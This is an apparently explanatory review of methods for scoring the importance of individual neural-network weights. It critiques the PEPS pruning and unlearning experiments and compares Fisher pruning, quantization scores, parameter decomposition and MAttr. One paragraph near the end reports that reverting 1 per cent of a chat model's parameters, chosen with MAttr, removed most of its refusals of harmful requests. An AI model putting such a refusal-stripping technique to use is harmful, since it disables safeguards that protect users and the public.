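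$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Here $P$ is precision, the share of pictures given the class's label that belong to the class, and $R$ is recall, the share of the class's pictures that get the label. The plots show the mean over 10 replicates with a 95 per cent confidence interval. For ImageNet the replicates presumably all use the same pretrained network, so the intervals reflect sampling randomness but not differences between trained networks.

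| Measure | Removing the highest scores first, compared with random removal |
|---|---|
| Mean gradient | Performance falls faster at all three radii |
| Gradient variance | Performance falls faster at all three radii |
| Stability | Falls more slowly at a small radius, faster at a large one |
| Consistency | Appears useful only at large radii |

All four measures differed significantly from random removal on CIFAR-10, and the overall trends were the same on ImageNet. Larger samples generally made the rankings more accurate. The ImageNet result is a little surprising, because the 32 pictures cover at most 32 of the 1,000 classes. The highest-scoring parameters probably serve many classes at once.

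Ranked in the same way, stability scores mark important weights at one radius and unimportant weights at another, and Payne and colleagues don't explain why. A user therefore can't tell how to interpret the scores at a chosen radius without running the pruning test first.

Payne and colleagues presented these results at ICPR 2024, a pattern recognition conference. A search for the paper's title finds copies and records of the paper but no independent replication. A replication could easily have a different title, so this is only weak evidence that none exists.

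### Erasing one class

In another experiment, Payne and colleagues computed the scores from pictures of a single CIFAR-10 class and then pruned as before. F1 for that class fell to zero, while F1 for the whole test set stayed at about 0.60. They call this a "resounding success" and suggest using the scores for unlearning, or removing what a network learned from part of its training data, for privacy or security.

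These figures come from the two most selective runs. Four measures, three radii and ten classes allow up to 120 runs, and the best two of a large set will look good partly by luck. The remaining runs are in a supplement.

An overall F1 of 0.60 is also consistent with a lot of damage to the other nine classes. If those nine were perfect and the erased class was at zero, the average would be 0.90. The practical ceiling is about 0.87, because the network must still label the 1,000 test pictures of the erased class. If it puts them all in one other class, that class's precision drops to a half and its F1 to 0.67. If the overall figure is an average over classes and the erased class is at zero, the other nine averaged 0.67. If they had averaged, say, 0.80 before pruning, they would have lost 0.13 on average.

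Zero accuracy on a class is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a badly damaged network often stops predicting some labels altogether. A useful control would be to swap the scores between classes. Pruning with scores computed from cat pictures should reduce accuracy on cats more than pruning with scores computed from dog pictures, and the reverse should hold for dogs.

Even if removing weights affected only the target class, that wouldn't prove the network had unlearned it. Lowering a class's bias in the output layer until the network never predicts that label also brings the class's F1 to zero and hardly affects the other classes. But the network retains everything it learned about the class, and restoring the bias restores the F1.

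A convincing demonstration would need more than F1 on test pictures. It would compare the pruned network with one trained from scratch without the class. It would also test whether a new output layer, trained on the pruned network's features, can still recognise the class, and whether the pruned network can relearn the class with a little retraining faster than it could learn a new one. For privacy, it would also have to show that an outsider can't work out which pictures were in the training data.

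### The missing rivals

The pruning experiments compare the scores only with random removal, and a ranking can beat random removal without identifying which trained weights matter. Batch normalisation, for example, has a trained scale and a trained shift for each channel. Setting a scale to zero removes all variation in that channel, while setting a shift to zero only moves the channel's values up or down. A ranking that always put scales before shifts would probably do more damage than a random order, even if it contained no information about which channels were important.

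The most informative baseline would be PEPS with a radius of zero, which uses the same 32 pictures but only the trained parameters. Without it, we can't tell from the experiments whether averaging over parameter settings adds anything to the ordinary gradient.

Several other scores for pruning already existed. The simplest is the weight's magnitude, $|\theta_j|$, which needs no data or gradients. SNIP, a method for pruning networks before training, uses the absolute value of gradient times weight, with the loss $L$ as the output:

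$$\left|\theta_j\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j}\right|$$

SynFlow, the data-free method from the 2020 paper on conserving synaptic flow, also scores each weight by gradient times weight. It makes all the weights positive, feeds in an input of ones, and recomputes the scores repeatedly as it removes weights.

Fisher pruning combines the size of the weight with its Fisher information $F_{jj}$. As Li and colleagues describe it in their work on recycling Adam's running averages, the score is

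$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_j^2\, F_{jj}$$

Near a minimum, the loss is roughly a parabola in each weight. The Fisher value approximates the curvature, so half the Fisher value times $\theta_j^2$ estimates how much the loss rises when the weight is set to zero. *GradMetaNet* (2025) gives the same score, without the factor of one half, for Optimal Brain Damage, a much older method. Its successor, Optimal Brain Surgeon, divides $\theta_j^2$ by the matching diagonal entry of the inverse Fisher matrix, which accounts for how the other weights could compensate.

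Neuron Shapley, published by Ghorbani and Zou in 2020, scores a neuron or filter by its average contribution to the network's performance when different sets of the others are present. If $V(S)$ is the performance with only the set $S$ switched on, and there are $n$ units in all, unit $i$ gets

$$\sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)\big]$$

Computing exact Shapley values takes too long for a large network, so Neuron Shapley samples orders of removal and concentrates on the units that look most important. Payne and colleagues cite it as a precedent for their pruning test and argue that it is less flexible than PEPS, but they don't compare the two in an experiment.

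The one-neuron network shows how these scores can disagree:

$$F = v \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(w x + b)$$

Let $w = 1$, $b = -1$ and $v = 2$, with the inputs 0.5, 1.5 and 3. Suppose again that the network fits its training data perfectly and the loss is half the squared error.

| Score | $w$ | $b$ | $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean gradient of the output (very small radius) | 3 | 1.33 | 0.83 |
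| Fisher information alone | 15 | 2.67 | 1.42 |
| Gradient times weight for the output, absolute value | 3 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Fisher pruning | 7.5 | 1.33 | 2.83 |
| **Actual rise in average loss when removed alone** | 2.83 | 1.5 | 2.83 |

Removing $w$ or $v$ raises the loss by the same amount, and removing $b$ raises it less. The mean gradient and the Fisher information both rank $b$ above $v$, because they don't include the weight's size, and $v$ is twice as large and so has further to move to reach zero. The two scores that include the weight's size rank $b$ correctly. Fisher pruning is exact for $v$, but it overestimates the effect of removing $w$, because the neuron switches off before $w$ reaches zero, and the loss then stops rising. SNIP's score would be 0 for all three parameters, since every loss gradient is 0 when the fit is perfect.

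### How the rivals compare in practice

Berman, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances*, compared several of these scores on the same trained networks. They used a small fully connected network and a small vision transformer, each trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds. They ranked the parameters from all layers together and removed the lowest-scoring ones first, a tenth of the network at a time. They didn't retrain between steps, because the results would then depend on how well the network recovered as well as on the quality of the score.

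Their summary figure is the average accuracy over the whole range of pruning, from none to all, as a fraction of the unpruned network's accuracy:

| Score | Small network, MNIST | Small network, CIFAR-10 | Transformer, MNIST | Transformer, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 0.907 | 0.633 | 0.764 | 0.678 |
| Fisher alone | 0.743 | 0.634 | 0.565 | 0.484 |
| Magnitude times root of Fisher, computed once | 0.891 | 0.890 | 0.783 | 0.751 |
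| The same, recomputed at every step | 0.924 | 0.893 | 0.865 | 0.791 |
| The same, with Fisher averaged along each weight's path to zero | 0.928 | 0.892 | 0.867 | 0.791 |

Fisher information alone did worse than magnitude in three cases and about the same in the fourth. With half of its parameters removed, the transformer kept only 29 per cent of its original CIFAR-10 accuracy when pruned by Fisher information alone, but more than 94 per cent when pruned by any version of the product. Berman and colleagues derive the product from the geometry of probability distributions, but it ranks weights in the same order as the existing Fisher pruning score, which is half the square of the product.

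The last row of the table is the closest test here of integrating over a parameter. The method moves each weight to zero in steps, computes its Fisher information at each step, and averages the values. This took 4.6 days for the transformer on CIFAR-10, compared with 37 seconds for the version that uses only the current network, and the result was the same. Recomputing the scores after each round of pruning helped much more than averaging along the path.

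These results suggest that PEPS's mean gradient and gradient variance would work better if they included the weight's size. They don't show how PEPS would have ranked, because Payne and colleagues compared weights only within a layer and removed the highest-scoring weights first. The table also doesn't include removing weights in random order, so it doesn't show whether Fisher information alone does better than chance.

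Li and colleagues compared Fisher pruning with random removal on an image classifier called VGG-13. Their approximation, which uses Adam's running average, did slightly worse than standard Fisher pruning but much better than random selection at every level of pruning, including the removal of 75 per cent of the parameters. An established score, and even a rough version of it, can therefore already beat random removal.

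Experiments on compression test a different change, because they round weights instead of removing them. While developing TACQ, Xiao and colleagues kept the rest of their method fixed and varied only the score that decides which few weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct stay at full precision. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which the uncompressed model gets 66.5 per cent and guessing gets 25:

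| Score | Accuracy at 2 bits (%) | Accuracy at 3 bits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 33.0 | 59.8 |
| Sum of signed gradients | 34.2 | 61.7 |
| Sum of squared gradients (empirical Fisher) | 41.8 | 62.2 |
| Sum of absolute gradients | 42.7 | 62.1 |
| Absolute value of gradient times weight | 47.9 | 63.3 |

Magnitude came last here, although it beat Fisher information in most of the pruning comparisons. This may be partly because removing a large weight changes it a lot, while rounding it may barely change it. Gradient times weight still did better than either factor alone.

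*TileQuant* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two scores with a random choice. It divides the weights of a language model into square tiles, keeps some tiles at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 8. With 5 per cent of the tiles of Qwen2.5-7B kept at 16 bits, perplexity (lower is better) was 9.93 when tiles were chosen by magnitude, 9.92 on average when they were chosen at random, and 9.85 when they were chosen by a score that multiplies each weight's magnitude by the typical size of its input. With 20 per cent kept, the figures were 9.78, 9.82 and 9.77. The differences are small because rounding to 8 bits does little harm, but they show that a plausible score can be no better than chance.

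### Many weights at once

Even if PEPS had beaten all these alternatives, the pruning test would provide little evidence about the score of any one weight, because it removes so many weights together.

In the one-neuron network, removing either $w$ or $v$ raises the loss by 2.83. Removing both also raises it by only 2.83, because removing either one already makes the output zero. The Shapley method splits this increase equally between them, giving each 1.42 when $b$ stays fixed. By contrast, if two identical neurons each supply half of the output, removing both raises the squared error four times as much as removing one.

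Importance scores change as pruning proceeds. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (Salim, Rinartha and colleagues, 2026) measured this change in Llama language models. It scored attention heads and the channels of other layers by summing absolute gradient times weight, removed some, and then scored the survivors again. The rank correlation between the survivors' old and new scores was 0.95 to 0.98 after 10 per cent were removed, and 0.69 to 0.77 after 50 per cent were removed. Survivors at the top and bottom of the ranking mostly stayed there, while those in the middle moved the most. Fisher scores showed the same pattern. Heads and channels are large groups of weights, and single weights may behave differently.

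Li, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleBITS*, found a stronger version of this problem in compression. They compressed a language model to 3 bits per weight and measured how much the loss changed when they restored one layer to higher precision. Gradients from the compressed model ranked the layers correctly, but those from the original model did not. Gradients from the compressed model also worked better for scoring single weights to choose 1 per cent to keep at 16 bits.

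This gives some support to the idea behind PEPS, that gradients at other parameter settings can be informative. But the useful settings in that experiment were close to where the network ended up. A pruned network has many weights at exactly zero and the rest at their trained values, unlike a random point in a ball. Averaging gradients over partly pruned networks would make more sense for predicting the effects of pruning.

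A few parameters can also cause most of the drop in a pruning curve. *ScaleBITS* cites evidence that removing one particular weight can severely disrupt a language model. Pruning 10 per cent of ResNet-18 removes over a million parameters. If a thousand of them caused the whole drop in F1, the curve would look the same whether the other parameters' scores were accurate or arbitrary.

Two scores can choose mostly different weights and perform about equally well. Zhang and colleagues compared their activation-based score with one based on gradient times weight. When each kept 1 per cent of the tiles of Llama-3.2-3B, only 8 per cent of the chosen tiles were the same, yet the perplexities were 12.54 and 12.52. Again, the choice of tiles could make little difference at 8 bits, so the test may not distinguish good rankings from bad ones, and the similar perplexities don't prove that both rankings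 were right.

A fall in performance does not show what the removed weights did. When Salim and colleagues removed 30 per cent of the prunable structures in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, its score on an instruction-following test fell from 0.74 to 0.41, while its scores on knowledge and reasoning declined more slowly. They argue that much of the loss on other tasks occurred because the model failed to answer in the expected form, or at all. So weights that seem necessary for arithmetic may be necessary only for presenting the answer.

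To test single scores directly, one could draw a few thousand weights at random, remove each one alone, and check how well its score predicts the change in loss. Loss would be a better measure than F1, because F1 changes only when a picture gets a different label, and removing a single weight will often change no labels.

### Signs and the order of removal

Payne and colleagues assume that multiplying all the scores by $-1$ would reverse their results, so that a ranking that picked out important weights would pick out unimportant ones instead. They leave this for later work. They presumably ranked the signed scores, because multiplying by $-1$ would not change a ranking by absolute value.

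The assumption is reasonable for gradient variance, which is never negative, but not for the mean gradient, which can be. If three weights of equal size have scores of 5, 0.1 and $-5$, removing them in signed order starts with 5, and removing them in reverse order starts with $-5$. The output is equally sensitive to both, and neither order starts with 0.1, the weight that matters least. Ranking by absolute value would put 5 and $-5$ at the top and 0.1 at the bottom.

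A ranking by mean gradient also ignores each weight's sign. It ranks weights of 0.5 and $-0.5$ equally if they have the same gradient, so they may be removed together, and their effects on the output then roughly cancel.

Descriptions of other pruning methods need to specify whether the sign of a score counts. *Pruning at Initialisation through the lens of Graphon Limit* (2026) distinguishes two versions of GraSP, a score that uses both the gradient and the curvature of the loss. One version keeps weights according to their signed influence, and the other keeps those with a large influence in either direction.

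It also matters when the program takes the absolute value. If it does so after averaging, averages of 5 and $-5$ get the same score, but a weight's positive and negative gradients can still cancel across pictures. Taking the absolute value before averaging prevents this. Xiao and colleagues found that summing absolute gradients gave 42.7 per cent accuracy at 2 bits, while summing signed gradients gave 34.2 per cent. They attribute the difference to signed gradients cancelling across examples. Zhang and colleagues take absolute values before adding up their gradient-based scores for the same reason.

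Payne and colleagues removed the highest-scoring weights first. They also propose ranking by several measures at once, and removing the lowest-scoring weights first, which is a separate test. A score could correctly identify the most important 1 per cent of weights and order the rest at random. Removing the highest first would then wreck the network almost immediately, and the score would look excellent. Removing the lowest first would do less damage than random removal because it would leave those important weights until the end, but it would choose among the other 99 per cent no better than chance. Shrinking a network requires a score that orders those other weights well too, and removing the highest first doesn't test that.

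## Is a single weight the right thing to explain?

Even a score that perfectly predicted how much the network loses when a weight is removed would only measure the weight's importance, not show what it does. The pruning experiments on Llama suggested that a weight that seems necessary for arithmetic may only help to present the answer.

When Payne and colleagues compute scores from pictures of one class, a high score suggests when the weight matters, which narrows down its possible functions. But a weight only links two neurons, so describing its function also requires knowing what signal it passes on and how later layers use that signal. The gradient multiplies these two factors, so we can't recover either one from the gradient alone. In the one-neuron network, the gradient of $w$ was $vx$, the outgoing weight times the incoming signal, and a gradient of 6 could come from $2 \times 3$ or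 $0.1 \times 60$.

### Weights that act together

Pruning also showed that a weight's importance can depend on which other weights are present. To see how the scores handle this, take three small networks, each with two weights $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and a fixed input of 1. All three have an output of 1, and all three fall to 0 if we remove both weights:

| Network | Output without $w_1$ | Gradient for each weight | IG score of each weight (baseline 0) |
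|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(w_1 + w_2,\ 1)$ | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| $(w_1 + w_2)/2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 + w_2 - 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

In the first network, we can remove either weight without harm, but not both. In the second, each weight supplies half of the output. In the third, both weights are necessary.

The gradient gives both backup weights a score of zero. The PEPS mean gradient does too if each weight moves by up to 0.5, because the sum of the weights never drops below 1. Someone removing the lowest-scoring weights would remove both and lose the whole output. IG does better because its path starts at zero, where the first network is not saturated.

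But IG gives the same scores in all three networks, and no other path could improve on this without violating symmetry or completeness. The two weights play the same role and have the same value, so symmetry requires equal scores, and completeness requires the scores to add up to 1. Any method with both properties therefore gives each weight 1/2, whether the other weight is a backup or is also needed.

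A score for the pair could distinguish the networks. If we take the output with both weights, subtract the outputs with each weight alone, and add the output with neither, we get $-1$, 0 and 1. But ResNet-18 has about 60 trillion pairs of parameters, and groups of three or more can interact too.

### Splitting the parameters into components

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the algorithms that networks learn, have faced a similar problem with larger units. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that a network's computations don't generally correspond to its neurons, attention heads or layers. One computation may span several layers, and a neuron may take part in several computations. The weights that connect neurons may also take part in several computations.

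They propose splitting the parameters differently. The idea is easiest to see in a layer with two inputs, two outputs and four weights:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the layer only ever receives the inputs $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. The first matrix on the right handles $(1, 1)$ alone, because the second maps it to zero. For $(1, -1)$, the reverse is true. Each input therefore needs only one of the two matrices, but it needs both of the nonzero weights on the left. Both computations also involve the two weights that are zero on the left, where their contributions cancel. If the inputs were $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ instead, splitting the layer into its two nonzero weights would be better. So the right units to explain depend on the data as well as the weights.

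Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses gradient descent to search for such a split. It trains a set of components, each as long as the network's full list of parameters, to add up to the original parameters. It also trains them so that as few as possible are needed for any one input, and so that each is simple, meaning that it spans few layers and responds to few patterns within each layer.

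To decide which components an input needs, APD estimates the effect of removing each one. For a network with one output, the estimate for component $P_c$ is

$$A_c(x) = \left| \sum_j \frac{\partial F(x, \theta)}{\partial \theta_j}\, P_{c,j} \right|$$

With several outputs, the estimate of a component's importance is the root mean square across them. APD then runs the network with only the highest-scoring components and trains them to reproduce the original output. If a component consists of a single weight at its trained value, the estimate is the absolute value of gradient times weight. APD therefore uses the same gradients as the per-weight scores, but adds them up over a direction in parameter space before estimating importance.

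Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks whose computations they knew. One network applied the same simple function, $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, to each of 100 inputs separately with only 50 neurons, so every neuron took part in several of the computations. APD found a component for each of the 100 computations, though some components also partly handled a second input. When they removed half of the components at random, the output barely changed as long as they kept those for the active inputs. In a version with the neurons divided between two layers, the components spanned both layers but were less clean.

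This is good evidence that APD can find the units when they exist, but it comes from networks built to have them. APD also needed a lot of compute and was very sensitive to its training settings, and Braun and colleagues considered it suitable only for toy models.

They suspect that the gradient estimate is one source of the trouble. It becomes unreliable when saturation shrinks the gradients, for example in the softmax function in language models' attention, and they suggest IG as a possible remedy. The network $\min(w_1 + w_2, 1)$ shows how IG could help. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are separate components, the gradient estimate is 0 for both, which leaves APD no basis for keeping either. IG assigns each 1/2.

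If we shrink one component to zero and leave the others alone, the integral equals the change in output from removing that component. We could get this number by running the network twice, without gradients, and it would be 0 for both backup weights. The integral only helps if all the components shrink together. One set of backward passes then scores every component, and the backups get credit. The drawback is that the path runs through shrunken versions of the whole network, as it did for the complete integral over inputs and parameters.

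### Components of a language model

The researchers next replaced the gradient estimate with something other than IG. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) describes adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD) and applies it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD splits each weight matrix into subcomponents. Each subcomponent detects a single pattern in the signals entering the matrix and adds a single pattern to the signals leaving it, like the two matrices in the example above. A subcomponent can involve every weight in its matrix, and the smaller matrices in this model have about 590,000 weights each.

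VPD trains the subcomponents together with a second network, which predicts how necessary each subcomponent is at each position in a text, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the prediction for a subcomponent is 0, removing all or part of it should not change the model's output, however much of the other unnecessary subcomponents is also removed.

That last condition is stricter than requiring the output to stay the same when all the unnecessary subcomponents are removed at once. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one does, so VPD counts both as necessary. Without the stricter condition, a decomposition could leave out work that the network does. It could also contain an artificial, narrow subcomponent for every kind of text, so that a single one seemed sufficient each time with the rest switched off.

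Nobody can test every combination of partial removals. An earlier version of the method drew them at random, which can easily miss the harmful ones. For example, 10,000 supposedly unnecessary subcomponents might have effects that simply add up, with each removal changing the output by 0.001, upward for half of them and downward for the other half. Removing a random fraction of each typically changes the output by only about 0.03, because the changes mostly cancel. Removing only those whose removal raises the output changes it by 5. VPD therefore also uses gradient ascent to search for the most damaging combination, which is the adversarial part of its name, and trains the decomposition to withstand it.

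An integral could not replace that search. If the output rises and then returns to its starting value as a subcomponent shrinks, the integral of its gradient is 0 even though the output changed along the way. An integral along one path also doesn't measure the effects of other combinations of removals.

The decomposition ended up with about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which the model needed 205 on average at each position. The loss on new text shows how well they reproduce the model:

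| Version of the model | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 |
| Unnecessary ones partly removed at random | 2.84 |
| Only those rated above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The loss rises from 2.71 to 3.02, a level the original model had already reached after 8 per cent of its training. So the selected subcomponents leave out a good deal of what the model learned later.

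The decomposition also holds up only against a weak search for harmful removals. Braun and colleagues used KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical, to measure how much the model's predictions changed. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search and 25.3 after 160. They argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but the results don't establish that the subcomponents rated unnecessary are irrelevant in every combination.

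VPD goes further than an importance score in describing functions. For example, the researchers found a pair of subcomponents in one attention layer that makes the model attend to the words just before the current one. The pair works across several attention heads. Removing its first subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent words, while removing other subcomponents of the same matrix had little effect. Examining the heads or weights one at a time would have split this computation into fragments.

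*Paper Summary*, by Goodfire, the company behind the method, describes a more direct test. The researchers found a subcomponent that recognises the eyes of emoticons and rewrote it so that the model would complete every emoticon with an "o", making a shocked face. The edit needed no training and had about as few side effects as fine-tuning, though fine-tuning performed better overall. Predicting what an edit will do is stronger evidence of understanding than predicting that removal will do damage. But the test covered only one edit to a small, self-contained behaviour.

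Integrals may still help trace how subcomponents affect one another. For the sentence "the princess lost her crown", the researchers drew a graph of the subcomponents that lead the model to predict "her" instead of "his". One route carries information about gender from "princess", and another responds to the verb "lost". Goodfire calls the link strengths in such graphs a rough approximation. Averaging gradients along a path might make these estimates more accurate where part of the network saturates, but this has yet to be tested.

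### Learning which changes matter

*Matryoshka Attribution* keeps the network's own weights as the starting point and asks which changes between two versions of a network produce a behaviour. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give a score to each row of each weight matrix, which in Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, is a group of thousands of weights. Their method, MAttr, learns the scores as follows:

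1. Start with a score of 0 for every row.
2. Draw a random budget $k$, the number of rows' worth of change to allow.
3. Convert the scores into fractions between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$, with higher scores getting larger fractions.
4. Move each row that fraction of the way from the first version of the network to the second.
5. Measure the loss of this mixed network, and adjust the scores by gradient descent to lower it.
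6. Repeat from step 2 with a new budget.

Because the budget keeps changing, the method has to learn one ranking of rows that works for every budget. The best 1 per cent of rows is therefore included in the best 2 per cent.

The method is closely related to IG. At the first step all the scores are equal, so every row moves by the same fraction and the mixed network lies on the straight line between the two versions. Arora and colleagues prove that with plain gradient descent, the expected scores after this step are proportional to a version of IG that emphasizes the middle of the path, minus the average score. They write out the proof for activations, but the same steps work for weights, where the result is essentially the line integral that FAIG uses to compare a fine-tuned network with its baseline.

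From the second step on, the rows no longer move together. High-scoring rows are already close to their new values when the method computes the gradients for the rest. In the network that needs both $w_1$ and $w_2$, the gradient for one weight can then reflect whether the other is close to its new value. An ordinary path integral fixes its path in advance, so it cannot adapt.

In one set of experiments, the researchers fine-tuned language models on narrow tasks, such as answering French questions in German. Keeping only the top-ranked 0.1 per cent of the weight changes recovered almost all the improvement on new examples of the task, but less of the improvement on the training examples. Side effects, such as also answering English questions in German, usually appeared only when more of the changes were kept. For some models and tasks, though, the intended behaviour and the side effect appeared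 together, so no part of the ranking separated them.

Another experiment returned 1 per cent of the parameters of the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to their values before instruction tuning. When the parameters were chosen with MAttr, this removed most of the model's refusals of harmful requests and largely preserved its other abilities. Its score on an instruction-following test fell from 74.7 to 71.7. When the same share of parameters was chosen with Expected Gradients, the score fell to 47.5. In this experiment, the path integral was clearly the worse guide to changing many weights at once.

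Arora and colleagues also tried both methods on single connections in a toy network where they knew the right answer. The network compresses 128 inputs into 16 hidden values, then produces 128 outputs. Multiplying its two weight matrices gives a "virtual weight" for each input-output pair. Some virtual weights correspond to links in the task, and the others are interference caused by the compression.

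Expected Gradients (apparently what the paper calls "Stepless IG" at this point) was best at finding the true links. It and MAttr both ranked the virtual weights almost perfectly by the effect of removing each one alone. MAttr did better when the researchers kept only the highest-scoring virtual weights and set the rest to zero, a test that includes interactions.

This is some of the most direct evidence that a path integral can rank single connections correctly. But the connections are products of two layers, not trained parameters, and the toy network has far fewer of them than a real model. The integral could reasonably provide a quick first ranking, which MAttr then improves.

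### Weights that matter on their own

Some single weights seem to be important in their own right. In 2024, researchers reported "super weights" in large language models, individual parameters whose removal makes a model's performance worse by orders of magnitude. If removing one parameter out of billions makes a model fail, an explanation of the model that omits that parameter is incomplete.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), however, reports that removing super weights does not do this kind of damage in every language model. In its experiments, training only the super weights, in groups of 100 to 8,192 parameters, reduced the accuracy of two OLMo language models to the level of random guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same layers improved accuracy.

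So a weight can be essential to a model and still be a bad one to adjust. Perhaps so much of the network relies on its exact value that any change disrupts the rest, though the experiment doesn't show why. LoRA, which makes coordinated changes across whole matrices, succeeded while training only 0.16 per cent as many parameters as the full model contains. Blocking LoRA's changes at the super weights' positions made no detectable difference.

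Super weights would make a good test for PEPS. A useful importance score should rank them at or near the top, and checking this takes only one removal per weight. The ordinary gradient could miss them, since removing a weight is a large change. IG applied to one weight at a time would find them, but it would only give the same number as removal, as with APD's components. The integral is worth computing only if it can pick out a few candidates from billions of weights without testing each one, which requires all the weights to share a path or a set of samples.

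Another approach is to build networks in which single weights are easier to understand. In 2025, researchers trained language models with most of their weights set to zero. When a neuron has only three incoming connections, we can trace each one to its source and examine what it contributes, which is much harder with thousands. The weights can still interact, as $w_1$ and $w_2$ did, but there are fewer combinations to check.

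Such networks also make zero a more natural baseline, since most of their weights are already zero. A path integral from zero could then help rank the remaining connections. PEPS would need a change, because sampling from a ball moves every weight, including those at zero. This would add connections that the trained network doesn't have and could give them high scores. NoiseGrad's noise is proportional to each weight, so it would leave the missing connections at zero.
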